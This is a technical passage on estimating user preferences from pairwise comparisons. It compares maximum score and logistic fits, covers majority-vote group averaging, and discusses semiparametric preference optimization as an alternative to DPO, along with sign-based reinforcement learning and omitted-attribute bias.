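A logistic learner's error shrinks like 1/√n if its choice curve is correct. Kim and Pollard proved in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990) that the maximum score estimator's error shrinks only like n^(−1/3).

A rough calculation, ignoring constants, shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose a candidate's direction is off by a small angle δ. It disagrees with the true weights on a share of questions proportional to δ. These questions are near-ties, so the user favours the better reply by a margin that is also proportional to δ. After n answers, the true weights match about nδ² more answers than the candidate does, while chance shifts this difference by about √(nδ). The difference outweighs chance only when δ is larger than about n^(−1/3).

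The table gives the typical angular error for a user with two attributes, weights of length one and β = 1, when the feature differences are uncorrelated and normally distributed with variance 1. The figures are large-sample approximations.

| Answers | Logistic fit with the right curve | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13° | 20° |
| 1,000 | 4.0° | 9.3° |
| 10,000 | 1.3° | 4.3° |
| 100,000 | 0.4° | 2.0° |

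To get within 1°, the logistic learner needs about 16,000 answers and maximum score needs about 800,000.

A logistic fit with a lasting error can therefore remain the better choice for a long time. If a wrong model leaves the fit's limit 5° off, and its random errors are otherwise like those in the table, maximum score becomes more accurate after about 5,500 answers. If the limit is 10° off, this takes about 560 answers. An assistant that asks 20 questions would rarely benefit from using maximum score.

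The error falls faster for users who are reliable on near-ties. If the margin in favour of the better reply doesn't shrink with δ, the true weights lead by about nδ answers and the error falls like 1/n. The error-free user, for whom the standard update did badly, is the easiest case for maximum score once the questions vary. With the same normally distributed differences, 1,000 answers from this user leave a range of possible directions about 0.4° wide.

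*Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) reported such differences in speed in simulations before Kim and Pollard published their theorem. The simulations compared maximum score with a logistic fit on samples of 25 to 400 yes-or-no choices, with two weights to estimate. In four of the six set-ups, the spread of the maximum score estimates fell like n^(−0.36) to n^(−0.40). In a fifth, where people were as reliable on close choices as on easy ones, it fell like 1/n.

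Which method was more accurate depended mostly on whether the noise differed between questions. When it differed strongly, the logistic fit had 1.1 to 9.4 times the typical error of maximum score, and in one set-up it got the sign of a weight wrong. When the noise was the same for every question or differed only mildly, maximum score had 1.2 to 3.8 times the typical error of the logistic fit. Noise that wasn't logistic did little harm to the logistic fit if its shape was the same for every question. Manski and Thompson suggest running both methods and distrusting the logistic fit if the two estimates differ markedly. This check is sensible with thousands of answers, but with 100 the estimates can easily be 20° apart by chance.

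Error bars are also hard to compute. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, points out that applied researchers can't use Kim and Pollard's limiting distribution for inference. Manski and Thompson tried the bootstrap, which re-estimates the weights on random resamples of the data, but the standard version turned out to be inconsistent for estimators of this kind. Horowitz replaces the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper as data accumulate. If the choice probabilities vary smoothly enough, the error shrinks like n^(−2/5) or faster, and researchers can compute conventional confidence intervals. Manski and Thompson cite a 1984 result by Chamberlain showing that no well-behaved estimator can reach a rate of 1/√n without stronger assumptions.

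### Averaging a group by majority

Maximum score can also recover a group's average preference. A Bradley-Terry fit to the group's pooled answers distorts that average by discounting people with strong preferences. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues recovers the average by picking the weights that agree with the most answers from the whole group. It assumes that people's tastes are symmetric around the average, so that every deviation is as common as its opposite.

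The proof is short. Let t be the first option's average advantage in utility over the second, and e one person's deviation from that average. This person picks the first option with probability σ(t + e), so the share of people who pick it is

share(t) = average of σ(t + e)

The share rises with t because σ is increasing. At t = 0, each person with deviation e has a counterpart with −e, and σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, so the share is one half. The majority therefore picks the first option exactly when t is positive.

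Two groups of equal size are always symmetric around their average. In the earlier example, the groups' weights on helpfulness and humour were (5, 0) and (0, 1), so one point of helpfulness was worth five points of humour on average. The pooled fit gave only 1.8, while the sign estimator converges to five.

If 60% of users want humour and 40% want help, the symmetry fails. A reply that is two points funnier than the alternative but one point less helpful wins 53% of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.8 units lower. The symmetry fails in the same way for the option that 70% of people mildly liked and 30% strongly disliked, because that option wins a narrow majority.

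The proof also applies to a single user whose tastes fluctuate symmetrically from one answer to the next. It still holds if the user tends to favour the first reply, as long as the assistant shows the replies in random order.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the angular error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is the same for any number of attributes d, although the size of the bound depends on d. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes typically have rates like n^(−1/d), so they slow down as attributes are added. The bound requires near-ties among the questions and some people close to the average in every direction. The two-camp example doesn't meet the second requirement, so the estimate converges there without a guaranteed rate.

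Finding the best weights is harder than in a logistic fit. The score jumps whenever a predicted winner changes and is flat in between, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. No known method maximises the score quickly in every case. Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve and sharpen it during training. The logistic loss would be easier to use, but it would bring back the pooled fit they are trying to avoid.

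In their test on the simulated survey respondents described earlier, the method reduced angular error from 63° to 41° and disagreement from 12% to 8% of pairs, although the researchers had not made the respondents' tastes symmetric. With the more varied tastes, its error was 50° and its disagreement 11%, still well below the standard fit's. It also beat an algorithm that used respondents' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

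An error of 41° is still large, and would cause disagreement on about 23% of pairs if the replies differed equally in all directions. The actual disagreement is 8%, which suggests that much of the error is in directions along which these replies hardly differ. The error could matter more with other replies.

### Fitting a language model with an unknown curve

Kallus drops the assumed link function when training a language model. Such training usually seeks high reward while limiting how far the model moves from its original version, the reference model. If the limit uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy (the model's probabilities for each reply) satisfies

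log [policy(reply) / reference(reply)] = reward(reply)/τ + a constant for the prompt

where τ depends on how strict the limit is. For two replies to the same prompt, the constant cancels. The difference between their log ratios, called the index t, is then proportional to the difference in reward. The user prefers the first reply with probability Ψ(t) for some rising curve Ψ.

Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the choice depends on the two replies only through one number. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method, assumes that Ψ is logistic. Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization treats it as unknown and offers three estimators:

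- The profiled estimator (PSPO) finds, for each candidate policy, the rising curve that makes the answers most probable, then compares policies by that probability.
- The orthogonalised estimator (OSPO) estimates the curve by averaging the answers to questions with similar indices. Its design makes small errors in the curve nearly harmless, because they affect the policy roughly through their square.
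- The ranking estimator (RSPO) compares questions with each other. A pair in which the first reply won should have a higher index than a pair in which it lost.

For simple classes of policy, Kallus proves error rates close to 1/√n for the second and third estimators, which can improve on the cube-root rate because they assume that one curve applies to every question. The first estimator converges, but its rate is unknown. Maximum score uses only whether the index is above or below zero, so its information comes mostly from near-ties. The ranking estimator compares each index with many others and also uses the difference between a clear preference and a slight one. In 1993, Sherman proved a 1/√n rate for a similar ranking method that estimates a short list of weights.

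The user described earlier, who skims, can satisfy the common-curve assumption because their reliability rises with the utility difference, though more slowly than the logistic curve predicts. A user who is careless about all long replies, no matter how much the replies differ in utility, violates the assumption. Maximum score can handle both users.

An unknown curve creates an identification problem, because a learner can stretch the index and bend the curve to compensate without changing the predictions. Kallus therefore assumes that two indices related by an increasing transformation lead to the same policy. This assumption holds when each prompt has at least three possible replies and the replies are varied enough, because indices add up. If A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 1, A must be ahead of C by 2. A transformation that preserves all such sums can only multiply every index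 by the same number, and the limit on distance from the reference model then fixes the scale.

Kallus also assumes that the model can represent the best policy. If it can't, each of the three estimators will probably converge to its own best approximation. That policy may fit the answers well but earn less reward than another the model could represent, which is the problem of pseudo-true values again.

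In the first experiment, simulated users chose between actions according to an average of two logistic curves shifted by s in opposite directions. At s = 0 the curve is logistic. At s = 1.5, an option ahead by 0.5 is chosen 51% of the time and one ahead by 2 is chosen 94% of the time, so these users hardly notice small differences. Kallus trained small neural policies with ten possible actions on 1,000 comparisons and repeated this 1,000 times for each method. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, DPO deteriorated, and so did RSPO, whose practical version uses a logistic loss. PSPO was less accurate but roughly stable, and OSPO did best throughout.

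The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated preferences between two replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Another model supplied the true rewards. DPO again performed worse as the curve moved away from the logistic shape, while the three alternatives were less affected. RSPO, which was not the best estimator in the smaller first experiment, was the most stable here, and OSPO and PSPO were noisier. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively. Neither experiment tested users whose curve changes from question to question.

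### Learning behaviour from majority votes

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, apply the majority principle to reinforcement learning without estimating a reward. Their algorithm changes the agent's parameters slightly in a random direction, and a judge compares the behaviour of the old and new versions several times. If most votes favour the new version, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction. Otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction. It assumes only that the link function rises, treats both options alike and isn't flat at zero. Zhang and Ying prove that the agent approaches a point where no small change improves its average return, up to an error that depends on how well the judge can distinguish similar policies.

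When outcomes are skewed, a policy with a lower average return can win most comparisons of single attempts because it usually does slightly better, even though it sometimes fails badly. In the theory, the judge therefore compares averages over batches of attempts. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not judge large batches accurately.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, with a simulated judge that followed either a logistic or a linear link function. A closely related method, ZPG, also estimates the size of each difference by assuming a logistic link. These are the average returns of the final policies:

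| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO, updated during training | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |

Using the wrong link lowered ZPG's scores by 388 and 248 points, but ZPG still did far better than DPO, probably because a wrong link distorts the size of a difference without changing its sign. The judge compared single attempts in these tests, which was safe because the simulated robots behave almost deterministically. ZPG needs a new comparison for every update, so it suits a simulator better than a person answering an assistant's questions.

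### What a majority leaves out

None of these methods recovers how strongly the user feels. With varied questions, maximum score can find the direction of the weights but not their length, so it can't distinguish a mild preference from an intense one. If the reward can be any function, it finds even less, because, as Kallus notes, any reward that picks the same winners fits equally well, however large it makes the gaps between options. An assistant needs the sizes of those gaps to weigh a small gain in one reply against a large loss in another.

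The published estimators also return a single best answer rather than a posterior. A Bayesian learner that picks questions by expected information gain needs a posterior to calculate that gain. The step update produces one, but its width depends on the designer's choice of g.

Leaving out an attribute biases maximum score estimation just as it biases a logistic fit. The user in the earlier example had weights of 0.5 on helpfulness, 0.5 on brevity and 0.3 on humour, and the scoring program ignored brevity. If the feature differences are normally distributed, then among pairs with the same differences in helpfulness (h) and humour (m), the user's real advantages are spread symmetrically around 0.2h + 0.3m, so the reply with the higher value of 0.2h + 0.3m wins most comparisons. Maximum score therefore converges to a ratio of 2 to 3 between helpfulness and humour, although the user's own ratio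 is 5 to 3.

Systematic errors do harm when they make the worse reply win more than half the time. Suppose a user with β = 1 favours longer replies by the equivalent of 0.3 units of utility, without actually wanting them. If the shorter reply is better by 0.2, the longer one wins 52.5% of the time, and maximum score treats it as the better reply just as if it had won 95%. If the shorter reply is better by 0.4, it still wins most of the time, and the bias does no damage on that question. The bias cancels out across many questions when length is unrelated to the scored attributes, but when helpful replies tend to be long, the estimate gives helpfulness too much weight.
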